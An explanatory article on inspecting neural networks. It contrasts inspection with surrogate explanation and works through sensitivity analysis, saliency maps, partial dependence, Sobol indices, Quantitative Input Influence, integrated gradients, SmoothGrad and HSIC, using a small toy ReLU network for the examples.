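# Model inspection of neural networks: sensitivity analysis, activation maximisation and their limits

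## Inspecting a model and explaining it: the difference

Model inspection is the study of one property or part of a machine-learning model whose overall workings are hidden or too complex to follow. Someone inspecting an image classifier might measure how its output changes when the input changes (sensitivity analysis), or search for the image that most strongly activates one of its internal parts (activation maximisation). Much of the research called explanation builds a simpler model to stand in for the original, which neither of these methods does. This difference determines what kind of evidence can support or undermine a result.

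In *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) sorted the methods of the time by the problem each one addresses. They formally defined a black box as a model whose internals an observer either does not know, or knows but cannot interpret. A large neural network is therefore a black box even to its developers, even though they can print every number in it. Guidotti still gives the same definition in *Explainability*, his lecture slides for 2025/26.

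### A trained network as a function

A classifier is a function b from X^m to Y that takes the m input features of a case and returns a label from the set Y. The features might be a loan applicant's age and income, or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. During training, a learning procedure uses a dataset D of labelled examples to adjust the numbers inside the model until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. The numbers then stay fixed, so b is an ordinary function.

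In a neural network, most of those numbers are weights. The network's units are arranged in layers. Each unit takes the values from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum s through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is max(0, s), which returns s when s is positive and zero otherwise. A unit's activation is the value it returns for a given input. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and a deep network has several. The output layer of a classifier usually has one unit per class, which gives the score for that class. The prediction is the class with the highest score, and a last step often converts the scores into probabilities.

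Two inputs and two hidden units are enough to see all this at work. Let x1 and x2 each lie between 0 and 1, and let

h1 = max(0, 2x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

This toy network is untrained, and its weights are round numbers that keep the arithmetic short. At the input (0.5, 0.8), h1 has an activation of 0.8 and h2 has an activation of 0.3, so y is 1.1. Each hidden unit's activation is either zero or positive, which divides the square of possible inputs into four regions, each with a different formula for y.

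| Region | h1 | h2 | y | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 ≤ x1 and 2x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |
| x2 > x1 and 2x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | 0 | x2 − x1 | x2 − x1 | 1/6 |
| x2 ≤ x1 and 2x1 + x2 > 1 | 2x1 + x2 − 1 | 0 | 2x1 + x2 − 1 | 5/12 |
| x2 > x1 and 2x1 + x2 > 1 | 2x1 + x2 − 1 | x2 − x1 | x1 + 2x2 − 1 | 1/3 |

The gradient of y at a given input is a list of slopes, one for each input variable. Each slope is how fast y rises as that variable rises and the others stay fixed. At (0.5, 0.8) the gradient is (1, 2). At (0.2, 0.4) it is (−1, 1), so raising x1 lowers the output there. Hidden units also have gradients. The gradient of h2 is (−1, 1) wherever x2 exceeds x1, and zero where x2 is smaller. Software computes the gradients of large networks by applying the chain rule layer by layer, backwards from the output. Training uses the gradient of the error with respect to the weights,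 while inspection keeps the weights fixed and uses gradients with respect to the input.

Most neural networks for images have convolutional layers. Such a layer slides a small grid of weights, say three by three, across the image and computes a weighted sum of the nine pixels under the grid at each position. Because the same nine weights apply at every position, the results form a map of where a certain local pattern occurs in the image. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the map has 26 by 26 numbers. A set of weights together with its map is called a channel. A layer may have hundreds of channels, and the next layer takes all their maps as input. The word "unit" can mean either a single neuron or a whole channel. Units, channels and layers are all subprocedures, which are parts of the computation that someone can study separately.

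### Four problems and what each returns

Guidotti and colleagues split the field into four problems. The preprint of their survey has the simplest formulas, in which each problem is to find a function that returns a particular kind of object.

Model explanation is the problem of finding f such that f(b, D) = c_g, where c_g is a global surrogate, a comprehensible predictor that imitates the black box b over the whole range of inputs. A further function then derives a set of explanations from c_g, for instance by printing it as rules. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1996, works this way. According to Guidotti, it grows a decision tree, and at each branching point it adds random cases that satisfy the conditions on the path so far. The black box labels those cases, and TREPAN then picks the test that best separates them. The tree therefore learns the black box's labels, whether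 or not they are right.

For outcome explanation, the formula is f(b, D) = c_l, where the local model c_l only has to imitate the black box b around one case x. Another function then derives an explanation of the decision on x from c_l. The best-known example is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. LIME generates random variants of x, labels them with the black box, and gives more weight to those close to x. It then fits a linear model to the weighted variants and returns the model's coefficients.

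Transparent design uses no black box. A learner L_c takes the dataset D and returns a model c that people can read, so L_c(D) = c. This model is usually a short rule list or a small decision tree.

That leaves inspection, with f(b, D) = v, where v is a representation of the model's behaviour.

Guidotti and colleagues mention a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and this example can illustrate all four problems. A global surrogate might be a short list of rules, the first being "if there is snow, predict wolf". An outcome explanation would pick out the snow in one photograph. For transparent design, one would discard the classifier and train a readable one. To inspect the classifier, one might plot the wolf score against the amount of snow, or look for a unit in the network that responds to snow.

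In the formulas, c_g, c_l and c are each predictors that take a new case and return a label, whereas the v of inspection is a picture or a text and cannot take a new case as input.

### Why fidelity does not apply

Fidelity, the standard score for a surrogate, therefore does not apply when the result is a plot or an image. Guidotti and colleagues define fidelity as the percentage of test cases on which c(x) = b(x), where c is the surrogate and b is the black box. A plot or an image provides no label c(x) to compare with b(x).

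A surrogate can have high fidelity and still misrepresent how an input affects the output, as the toy network shows. The network becomes a classifier if it outputs "yes" when y is greater than 1 and "no" otherwise. The linear surrogate fitted to y by least squares over the whole square is 1.125x1 + 1.25x2 − 0.4375. With the same cut-off, it agrees with the network on about 93% of the square. But the surrogate always increases with x1, whereas increasing x1 lowers y in one sixth of the square.

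Even a surrogate that matches the classifier on every input, and so has 100% fidelity, can mislead a reader about h2. One such surrogate adds x1, x2 and the larger of the two, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds 2. A reader of this rule would conclude that the two inputs are interchangeable. That is true of the label but false of h2, which is positive only when x2 is the larger.

Inspecting h2 means examining the unit itself. It returns zero on the half of the square where x2 does not exceed x1. On the other half it rises with x2 and falls with x1 at the same rate, reaching its maximum of 1 at (0, 1). These statements are exact, but they would not help someone imitate the classifier. At (0, 1), where h2 is largest, y equals 1 and the label is "no". At (0.8, 0.5), h2 is zero and the label is "yes".

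Inspection can still produce a wrong description. "h2 responds to large x2" sounds reasonable but fails at (0.9, 0.9), where h2 returns zero. Comparing the description with the activations of h2 reveals the error, without using the classifier's labels. Someone could turn the description into a predictor of h2 and score that, but the score would belong to a surrogate for the unit, which goes a step beyond inspection. Inspection needs some test of faithfulness, that is, of how far a result reflects what the model computes. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), who extended the 2018 survey, included faithfulness in a numerical comparison of some explanation methods, along with stability, robustness and running time.

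A high fidelity score does not make a surrogate an explanation. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt points out that researchers often call the approximating model itself "the explanation", whereas philosophers of science use the word for statements about the causes of something. He treats surrogates as tools from which people can derive such statements. Whether people can also derive them from a plot or an image produced by inspection is a philosophical question that the formulas do not settle.

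### Two wordings of the inspection problem

The definition of inspection changed between the preprint and the published survey. In the preprint, Guidotti and colleagues define it as providing a representation for understanding "how the black box model works" or why it "returns certain predictions more likely than others". This is broad enough to include model explanation, since a drawing of a decision tree that imitates the whole model is a visual representation of how the model works. The clause about predictions also comes close to covering outcome explanation. Under this definition, inspection differs from explanation in little except the type of object returned.

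Mittelstadt quotes the published wording, in which the representation is used to understand "some specific property of the black box model or of its predictions". Guidotti and colleagues give two examples of such properties, sensitivity to changes in an attribute and the components, such as neurons, that are responsible for specific decisions. The formula becomes r = f(b, X), where X is a set of inputs that need not be labelled. The formal definition now allows text as well as pictures, while the preprint's allowed only a visual representation. An image of what a single channel responds to fits the published definition easily, but it fits the preprint's wording only if what one channel among hundreds responds to counts as "how the model works".

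The published wording seems better because it specifies what the methods produce, but it is still loose. Agreeing with a particular decision tree on 93% of inputs is also a property of a black box, and Guidotti and colleagues say only that inspection does not *require* a global understanding of the model, which does not exclude methods that aim for one. They classify TreeView as an inspection method although its end product is a surrogate decision tree. They also open their review of inspection methods with the preprint's wording, so both versions appear in the published article.

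Later usage is not much more consistent. Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation User Interfaces*, describe sensitivity analysis as a way to inspect black boxes, as the 2018 survey does. They also write that activation maximisation "can produce a global interpretable model". By the 2018 definitions this is wrong as written, because an input that excites one unit does not assign labels to anything. They may mean that the result does not depend on any one case, and "global" is fair in that sense.

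### Inside the network and at its output

Model inspection methods need different levels of access to the model. Sensitivity analysis, as Guidotti and colleagues describe it in their survey, examines how predictions change as the input varies, which often requires only permission to query the model. Activation maximisation looks for inputs that maximise the activation of a certain neuron in a certain layer, which requires reading that neuron's activation. In the survey's list of inspection methods, three of the five sensitivity methods, and all five that plot the output against one or a few inputs, work on any kind of black box. All seven entries under activation maximisation are for deep neural networks only.

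The formula r = f(b, X) obscures this, because b is defined only as a function from inputs to labels. Suppose someone replaces h2 in the toy network with two identical units that each return max(0, (x2 − x1)/2), and adds both to h1. The output is unchanged for every input, so b is the same function and a sensitivity analysis of the output gives the same result. An inspection of the hidden units gives a different result, because there are now three units and no single one returns what h2 returned. If r is to describe hidden units, b has to stand for the network with its weights, not just the mapping from inputs to labels.

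In practice this depends on access to the model. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of practical methods for AI safety, uses "black box" in a narrower sense, for a model that an outsider can query without seeing its architecture or weights. The outsider can train a surrogate on pairs of inputs and outputs, and can vary the inputs and watch the output, but cannot inspect h2. The inputs (0.5, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.5) both return y = 1.1, although h2 is 0.3 for one and zero for the other.

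Mittelstadt distinguishes a model's functionality, meaning its internal calculations, from its behaviour, meaning the outputs that users see. Sensitivity analysis usually concerns behaviour, and activation maximisation usually concerns functionality. However, sensitivity analysis can also use the gradient of a hidden unit, and activation maximisation can also search for the image that maximises the score of an output class. Both methods examine a limited aspect of the model, and neither builds a substitute model to explain it.

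### Parts of a model, at one input or over all of them

Sensitivity analysis and activation maximisation each examine only part of what a network does. A sensitivity analysis runs the whole network, including the hidden units, but isolates one relation, such as how the output depends on x1. Activation maximisation isolates a subprocedure and ignores what the rest of the network does with its activation. Neither method explains a whole decision. For example, explaining why the toy classifier outputs "yes" at (0.5, 0.8) requires h1, h2, the sum and the cut-off. The slope for x1 is only one fact about that decision, and the input that maximises h2 is a fact about h2 rather than about the decision.

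Both kinds of result can be local or global. Guidotti and colleagues call a model globally interpretable when people can follow the reasoning that leads to every possible outcome, and locally interpretable when they can follow only the reasons for a single decision. The standard for inspection results is lower. A local result holds at or near one input, and a global result summarises the whole range of inputs. In the toy network, the slope of y with respect to x1 is −1 at (0.2, 0.4), which is a local result, and its average over the square is +1, which is a global one. Both figures are correct, but anyone who knew only the average would get the direction of the effect wrong at that input. The survey includes a local method from Baehrens and colleagues, who compute a vector that marks the features with most influence on one prediction, and a global method from Adler and colleagues, who obscure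 a dataset's features one at a time and plot how the model's accuracy changes.

For hidden units, the local question is which of them respond to a given input. A tool by Yosinski and colleagues displays this for a convolutional network while it processes an image or a video. The global question is which of all possible inputs a unit responds to most, and for h2 the answer is (0, 1). That answer is global in a restricted sense, because it covers every input but only one unit. Mittelstadt, following Molnar, uses the term "global interpretability at a modular level" for understanding a segment of the model without understanding the whole. He thinks this may be feasible for complex models, whereas understanding the whole is currently practical only for fairly simple ones.

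Inspection and explanation are hardest to tell apart when both describe a network's behaviour near a single input. Suppose LIME samples its variants of (0.2, 0.4) from within a distance of 0.08, where the toy network follows a single linear formula. If we ignore LIME's penalty on large coefficients, the fitted model has the coefficients −1 and 1, which are also the two slopes in the gradient. A user of LIME treats these numbers as a small predictor, which can have a fidelity score, while someone doing a sensitivity analysis reports them as a property of the network at that point. This overlap makes it hard to classify saliency maps, images that show how strongly each pixel affects a chosen output. Guidotti and colleagues put those of Simonyan and colleagues under outcome explanation, but concede that some of the papers they list there could equally well stand under inspection.

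## Sensitivity analysis: how the output changes with the inputs

Guidotti and colleagues credit Olden with first proposing sensitivity analysis as a way to inspect a neural network. The result of a local method depends only on the model and the input under study, while the result of a global method also depends on how the analyst varies the inputs, usually according to a probability distribution. Two analysts who choose different distributions can therefore get different results from the same model.

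### Slopes and steps

The basic local measure is the partial derivative. For a model f, the partial derivative with respect to the input x_i is the limit of

[f(x + t e_i) − f(x)] / t

as t shrinks to zero, where e_i is a vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass. Someone who can only query the model has to pick a fixed t and compute the fraction itself, the finite difference, which takes one extra run of the model for each input.

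In the toy network, y = max(0, 2x1 + x2 − 1) + max(0, x2 − x1), the gradient varies with the input. At (0.8, 0.5) only the first term is positive, and the gradient is (2, 1). At (0.2, 0.4) only the second term is positive, and the gradient is (−1, 1), so the sign for x1 flips. At (0.3, 0.1) both terms are zero and so is the gradient, even though raising x1 from 0.3 to 0.8 lifts y from 0 to 0.7.

A finite difference also depends on the step size. From (0.2, 0.4), a step of 0.05 in x1 gives −1, the same as the derivative. A step of 0.4 gives +1, because it ends in a region where y rises with x1. Each value is correct for its step size.

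A slope also depends on its input's units, which matters when ranking inputs by slope. If a loan model takes income in dollars, its slope for income is a thousand times smaller than if it takes income in thousands of dollars, although the model is otherwise the same. Analysts therefore usually rescale the inputs first, for instance by dividing each by its standard deviation. Pixels share a common scale, which is one reason gradients are easier to display for images than for tables.

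### Explanation vectors

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, applied the gradient to classifiers. If p(x) is the model's probability for the positive class, their explanation vector for a case x0 is the gradient of p at x0:

η(x0) = ∇p(x) at x = x0

The sign of each entry tells whether a small increase in that feature raises or lowers the probability, and the absolute value tells how fast. With more than two classes, they take the derivative of the probability that the case does *not* belong to the class g(x0) that the classifier assigned:

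ζ(x0) = ∂/∂x P(Y ≠ g(x0) | X = x) at x = x0

This reverses the sign convention. A positive entry in ζ means that raising the feature makes the assigned class less likely.

Some classifiers return only a label, which is constant except where it jumps from one class to another, so its derivative is zero or does not exist. For these models, Baehrens and colleagues fit a second classifier that estimates class probabilities from nearby labelled points, and differentiate that. As a measure of fidelity, this surrogate disagreed with the original on 2% of the test images in a test on handwritten twos and eights. The resulting vectors are the surrogate's slopes, and a surrogate that reproduces the original's labels does not necessarily reproduce its slopes.

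Their largest application used the gradient directly, without a surrogate. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, a probabilistic model but not a neural network, on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations. The inputs were counts of 142 molecular substructures. They computed explanation vectors for 4,512 other compounds and compared them with what chemists already knew. Nine out of ten substructures known to cause mutations had mostly positive slopes. All five substructures known to counteract them had negative slopes, and their mean rank by average slope was 138 out of 142.

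The local results revealed an exception that the averages missed. The epoxide substructure generally makes compounds mutagenic, and its slope was positive in most compounds. But its slope was just below zero in almost all the steroids that contained it, which fits a 1983 report by toxicologists that epoxides do not have this effect in steroids. This agreement is good evidence because the chemistry provided an independent standard. However, it tests the classifier and the explanation vectors together, so if the slopes had disagreed with the chemistry, either could have been at fault.

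### Saliency maps

For image networks, the gradient has one entry for every colour value of every pixel, which makes it natural to display it as an image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced the standard procedure:

1. Choose an image I0 and a class c, usually the class with the highest score. Take the class score S_c(I0) from the output layer, before the step that converts scores into probabilities.
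2. Keep the weights fixed and compute w, the derivative of S_c with respect to every input value at I0, by one backward pass.
3. Take the absolute value of each entry. For a greyscale image, this already gives one number per pixel. For a colour image, keep the largest of the three: M_ij = max over k of |w_ijk|, where i and j give the pixel's row and column and k runs over red, green and blue.
4. Display M as an image, with brighter pixels for larger values.

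Simonyan and colleagues start their justification from a linear model, S_c(I) = w·I + b, in which the size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function with slopes w approximates it close to the image I0. In their figures, they averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image.

Step 3 discards information. A pixel with slopes of 0.2 for red, −0.5 for green and 0.1 for blue has a saliency of 0.5. A pixel with a slope of 0.5 for all three colours has the same saliency, but brightening all three colours equally lowers the score slightly for the first pixel and raises it for the second.

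The map's appearance also depends on how the slopes are displayed. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) reports that absolute values gave clearer maps for photographs, while signed values suit handwritten digits, which are always white on black. It suggests this is because the sign depends on context: a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one give slopes of opposite sign. It also reports that a few pixels often have extremely large slopes. Unless these are capped, for instance at the 99th percentile, the rest of the map may come out almost black.

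Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the bright pixels fall on the object. In a public competition, they used the maps to draw boxes around objects, with a network trained only on image labels, not object positions. The error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, whose system had been trained on positions. The maps therefore contain information about where the object is. This does not show that the network relied on those pixels, since a network can also use the background. Randomisation and removal tests provide more direct evidence about which pixels the network relied on.

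### The same derivative for a hidden unit

In the toy network at (0.5, 0.8), the gradient of y is (1, 2), which is the sum of the gradients of the two hidden units, (2, 1) for h1 and (−1, 1) for h2. The slope of 1 for x1 therefore combines a slope of +2 through h1 with a slope of −1 through h2, and the output alone does not reveal these two slopes.

For a convolutional channel, one first reduces its map to a single number, for instance by picking one position or summing over all of them, and then starts the backward pass from that number. Simonyan and colleagues point out that the technique works for any layer, although they applied it only to class scores. A saliency map for a hidden unit shows which pixels the unit is sensitive to in one image, not what it responds to in general.

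### Curves over the whole range

The simplest global method plots the output against one input. Its difficulty is what to do with the others. The partial dependence of f on x_i averages over them:

PD_i(v) = E[f(v, X_rest)]

Here v is the value given to x_i, and X_rest is all the other inputs, distributed as they are in the data. To estimate the curve at v from n cases, one sets x_i to v in every case, leaves the other inputs unchanged, runs the model n times and averages the outputs. Repeating this for a range of values of v gives the whole curve.

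An individual conditional expectation curve, which Goldstein and colleagues proposed, leaves out the averaging. Each case j has its own curve:

ICE_ij(v) = f(v, x_rest of case j)

The partial dependence curve is the average of these individual curves. For the toy network, with both inputs independent and uniform between 0 and 1, three individual curves and the partial dependence curve are as follows.

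| x1 | y if x2 = 0.1 | y if x2 = 0.4 | y if x2 = 0.9 | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.50 |

The average dips slightly and then rises. That column alone does not show that for x2 = 0.4 the output first falls from 0.4 to 0.1 as x1 increases to 0.3, or that for x2 = 0.9 it rises from x1 = 0.05 onwards.

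Cortez and Embrechts used a closely related method, the variable effect characteristic curve, on a model that predicts the probability that a wine is of high quality. In the plot that Guidotti and colleagues reproduce, the curve shows the average predicted probability at each pH, and a histogram shows how many wines in the data have that pH. The histogram is useful because the model returns a probability for any pH, including values at which it had hardly any wines to learn from.

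Cortez also reduces such a curve to a single number, which can be the range of the predictions, the average size of the step from one prediction to the next (the gradient measure), or the variance of the predictions. For the toy network with x2 = 0.4 and x1 at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the predictions are 0.4, 0.15, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.4. The range is 1.25, the average step is 0.375 and the variance is 0.25. These numbers make it easy to draw a bar chart of the inputs, but they don't show the curve's shape.

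### Shares of the variance

Sobol indices divide up the variance of the output when all the inputs vary at once. Let Y be the output. The first-order index of an input is

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

To compute it, fix X_i at some value, average Y over all the other inputs, and see how much this average varies as the fixed value changes. S_i is the share of the variance that X_i accounts for by itself. The total index is

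T_i = E[Var(Y | X_rest)] / Var(Y)

T_i measures how much Y still varies when every input except X_i is fixed. It includes the effect of X_i alone and its interactions with other inputs. For independent inputs, T_i is at least as large as S_i, and any difference between them comes from interactions.

The product y = x1 x2 is the extreme case. If both inputs are independent and uniform on [−1, 1], each has mean 0 and variance 1/3, so y has mean 0 and variance 1/9. For any fixed x1, the mean of y is x1 times the mean of x2, which is 0. The first-order index of x1 is therefore 0, and by symmetry so is that of x2. For a fixed x2, the variance of y is x2²/3, which averages to 1/9 over x2. This is the whole variance of y, so the total index of x1 is 1, and by symmetry so is that of x2.

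The partial dependence curve of x1 is also flat at 0, for the same reason that its first-order index is 0. But each individual curve is a straight line with slope x2, rising for half of the cases and falling for the other half. An analyst who looked only at partial dependence curves or first-order indices would therefore conclude that neither input matters, even though the output depends entirely on these two inputs.

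### Quantitative Input Influence

Datta, Sen and Zick introduced Quantitative Input Influence in 2016, with reports on automated decisions about people in mind. The analyst first chooses a quantity of interest Q, such as the probability that a certain applicant gets a "yes". The influence of input i is

influence(i) = Q(X) − Q(X_rest, U_i)

where U_i is a random value for input i, drawn from the values that occur in the data but independently of the person's other inputs. In words, it is how much the quantity changes on average when a random value replaces the real one.

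With a cut-off of 1, the toy network outputs "yes" at (0.8, 0.5), where y is 1.1. If x1 becomes a random number between 0 and 1 while x2 stays at 0.5, the output remains "yes" only when x1 is above 0.75, which happens a quarter of the time. The influence of x1 is therefore 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If x2 becomes random instead, the output is "yes" when x2 is above 0.4, so the influence of x2 is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Unlike a slope, these figures reflect large changes in an input and measure their effect on the decision.

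The two influences add up to 1.15, although the probability of a "yes" could fall by at most 1. They need not sum to the total effect, because they come from separate experiments and their effects overlap. Datta and colleagues therefore also replace sets of inputs together, and average the extra effect of each input over the sets it can join. This average is the Shapley value, which is used in game theory to divide a joint result among the participants.

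### Flat regions and noisy slopes

The gradient with respect to a feature can be zero even when that feature contributes a lot to the output, an effect called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). As x rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though setting x to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

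Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα, for α from 0 to 1

In the example, with the baseline at 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path to x = 2 and 0 over the second half. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. In general, the values for all the features add up to f(x) − f(x′), so each value is a feature's share of the change in the output.

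In practice, a sum of gradients at points along the line approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, and used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. The method therefore takes tens or hundreds of times as much computation as a plain gradient, which is still practical for one image.

The more serious problem with integrated gradients is the choice of baseline. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a black baseline for images, but then x_i − x′_i is zero for every black pixel, so black pixels get no share however much the network depends on them. Smilkov and colleagues make the same complaint about maps that multiply the gradient by the pixel value, which would never highlight a black ball on a white background even if the classifier recognised it. The toy network has a similar problem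 at (0.3, 0.1). With a baseline of (0, 0), the whole line from baseline to input lies in the flat region, so integrated gradients return zero for both inputs, as the plain gradient does. With a baseline of (0.8, 0.1), x1 gets −0.7. The method fixes saturation only where the line from the baseline leaves the flat region.

Baehrens and colleagues suggest another solution for an input at the top of a peak, where all first derivatives are zero. The second derivatives show the line along which the probability falls fastest, but not which way to move along it. They note that this does not help on a plateau. It does not help in the toy network either, because the formula in each region is linear and its second derivatives are all zero.

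The opposite trouble is a gradient that changes too much. Smilkov and colleagues followed the slopes for one pixel while they added a tiny amount of noise to an image. The picture looked the same to a person and the network kept classifying it correctly, but the slopes swung up and down considerably. They suspected that much of the speckle in saliency maps comes from such swings. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of n noisy copies of the image:

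M̂(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise), with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ

They found that a noise level of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values looked best, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. The evidence for the method is visual. They had no correct answer to compare the maps with, so they judged the maps of 200 images by how neatly the bright areas covered the object. They acknowledge this and say they do not know whether the speckle is an artefact or a true picture of how the network decides.

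The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes SmoothGrad's results as slightly less precise locally than the plain gradient. In the toy network, the loss of precision can be large. At (0.2, 0.4), the slope for x1 is −1. The average slope is about −0.55 with 10% noise and about −0.11 with 20% noise (if noisy inputs may fall outside the square). Both noise levels are within the recommended range. The average is the exact slope of a blurred version of the network, so its usefulness depends on whether one wants to know about that version.

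### Inputs that act together

For y = x1 x2, a method that moves one input away from a neutral value of 0 and puts it back before trying the next will find no effect, because the output stays at 0. The same problem occurs in images. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) describes how hiding only one eye or only the mouth in a photograph of a face may hardly change a network's score, while hiding both changes it a lot.

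In principle, one could hide every possible combination of an input's parts, but an image cut into 64 patches has about 18 billion billion combinations. In *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks*, Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols (2021) call this combinatorial explosion the main challenge for perturbation-based methods. They describe the gradient as a substitute that needs only one forward and one backward pass but gives noisy results, especially in large networks.

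Total Sobol indices avoid listing the combinations. To apply them to an image, one divides it into d patches and generates random masks that each hide some of the patches. The network scores every masked copy. A patch's total index is the share of the variance in the score that involves that patch, including its interactions with other patches. According to Novello and colleagues, the classical estimate takes p² runs of the network to reduce the error to the order of 1/√p, and a newer design takes p × (d + 2). With 64 patches and p = 100, the newer design takes 6,600 runs for one image. The total index also does not show which other patches a patch interacts with.

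Novello and colleagues replace variance with a general measure of dependence, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion or HSIC. They use p random masks, in which each patch has an even chance of being visible, and run the network once per mask. For each patch they compute

HSIC_i = trace(K H L H) / (p − 1)²

K is a table of how similar each pair of masks is at patch i, L is a table of how similar the network's scores are for each pair, and H subtracts averages. The value is high if masks that agree about the patch also tend to have similar scores. The calculation takes on the order of p² arithmetic steps but only p runs of the network, and the runs take most of the time. The method is reportedly up to eight times as fast as the best earlier method that needs only queries, with comparable faithfulness scores.

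An output can depend on an input even when that input's first-order Sobol index is 0. In y = x1 x2 on [−1, 1], the average of y is the same for every x1, so the first-order index of x1 is 0, but the spread of y shrinks as x1 approaches 0. With suitable similarity measures, HSIC is zero only for independent quantities, so x1 has a positive HSIC. If x1 and x2 can only be −1 or 1, however, y is equally likely to be −1 or 1 whatever x1 is, so the HSIC of each input alone is also zero.

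To detect effects that depend on two patches together, Novello and colleagues chose similarity measures that let them subtract the two separate values from the value for the pair. In their example, a puma's whiskers matter only in combination with other areas. This method recovers some of what single-patch maps miss, but 64 patches already form 2,016 pairs, and an effect that needs three patches at once does not appear in any pair.

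### Combinations that do not occur

Partial dependence, Sobol indices and Quantitative Input Influence all combine values of one input with values of other inputs that may never occur with it. In the wine data, the inputs include both pH and measurements of acidity, so setting the pH of a very acidic wine to a high value describes a wine that nobody could make. A photograph masked with black squares is a milder case. The network still returns a score for such inputs, but nothing in its training constrained that score.

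The toy network shows how large the error can be. Suppose x1 always equals x2 in the real data, and each is uniform between 0 and 1. Then h2 is always 0 and y = max(0, 3x1 − 1). At x1 = 0.1, the output is therefore always 0, but the partial dependence is 0.425 because the average includes inputs such as (0.1, 0.9), which never occur.

Sobol indices lose their meaning here as shares of the output variance. Knowing either input determines y completely, so each has a first-order index of 1. But fixing either input also fixes the other, so both total indices are 0, even though an input's total index should include its first-order index.

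The remedy is to sample the other inputs conditionally, that is, only from values that go with the fixed one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), sets out both options for a set S of inputs that keep their values:

marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X′_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The marginal version draws the remaining inputs X′_rest from a reference distribution that does not depend on x_S. The marginal and conditional versions agree in general only if the inputs are independent. In the example, the conditional version gives 0 at x1 = 0.1, as it should for real data.

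Conditional sampling has two drawbacks. First, it requires estimating how all the remaining inputs are distributed given the fixed ones, which is hard with hundreds of inputs and harder with pixels. Second, even with a perfect estimate, it can make an input seem to matter when the model never uses it. Suppose a model ignores x1 and returns x2. If the two are always equal in the data, the conditional average rises with x1 exactly as it does with x2.

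This second drawback matters a lot for inspection, which aims to find out what the model computes. The marginal version describes the model itself, though partly for inputs on which nobody will use it. The conditional version describes the model and the data together, so it is better for someone who wants to know what the predictions will look like in practice. Cortez and Embrechts reported a histogram next to the curve. This identifies individual values that are rare, but not rare combinations of values.

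### What would change a score and what produced it

Even an exact slope for a realistic input may not be what a reader needs, because it measures how the output responds to changes in a feature rather than how much that feature contributes to the current output. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish heatmaps of the pixels most relevant to a decision from heatmaps of the parts to which it is most sensitive, and cite Simonyan and colleagues for the second kind. For example, in the linear model y = 10x1 + x2, the slopes are always 10 and 1, but at (0.1, 5), x1 contributes 1 to the output and x2 contributes 5.

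Integrated gradients measure how much each input contributes to the output. The comparison below with the plain gradient uses the toy network and a baseline of (0, 0), where y is 0.

| Input | y | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.5) | 1.1 | (2, 1) | (0.84, 0.26) |
| (0.5, 0.8) | 1.1 | (1, 2) | (−0.06, 1.16) |
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | (−1, 1) | (−0.2, 0.4) |
| (0.3, 0.1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

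At (0.5, 0.8) the signs for x1 differ. Raising x1 slightly from here would raise the output, but between (0, 0) and this point, increasing x1 lowered the output over more of the path than it raised it. A loan applicant who wants to improve a score needs the gradient or, better, a finite difference of a realistic size. Someone asking why the score is 1.1 instead of 0 needs the second column of pairs.

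Unlike slopes, contributions depend on how a joint effect is divided among the inputs, and there is more than one way to divide it. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two inputs, min(x1, x2), at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients assign the whole output to x1, because x1 is the smaller input all along the line from the baseline to (1, 3). The Shapley value assigns half to each input, because the output stays at 0 until both have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective. They also concede that integrated gradients do not address interactions between inputs, such as the one in this example.

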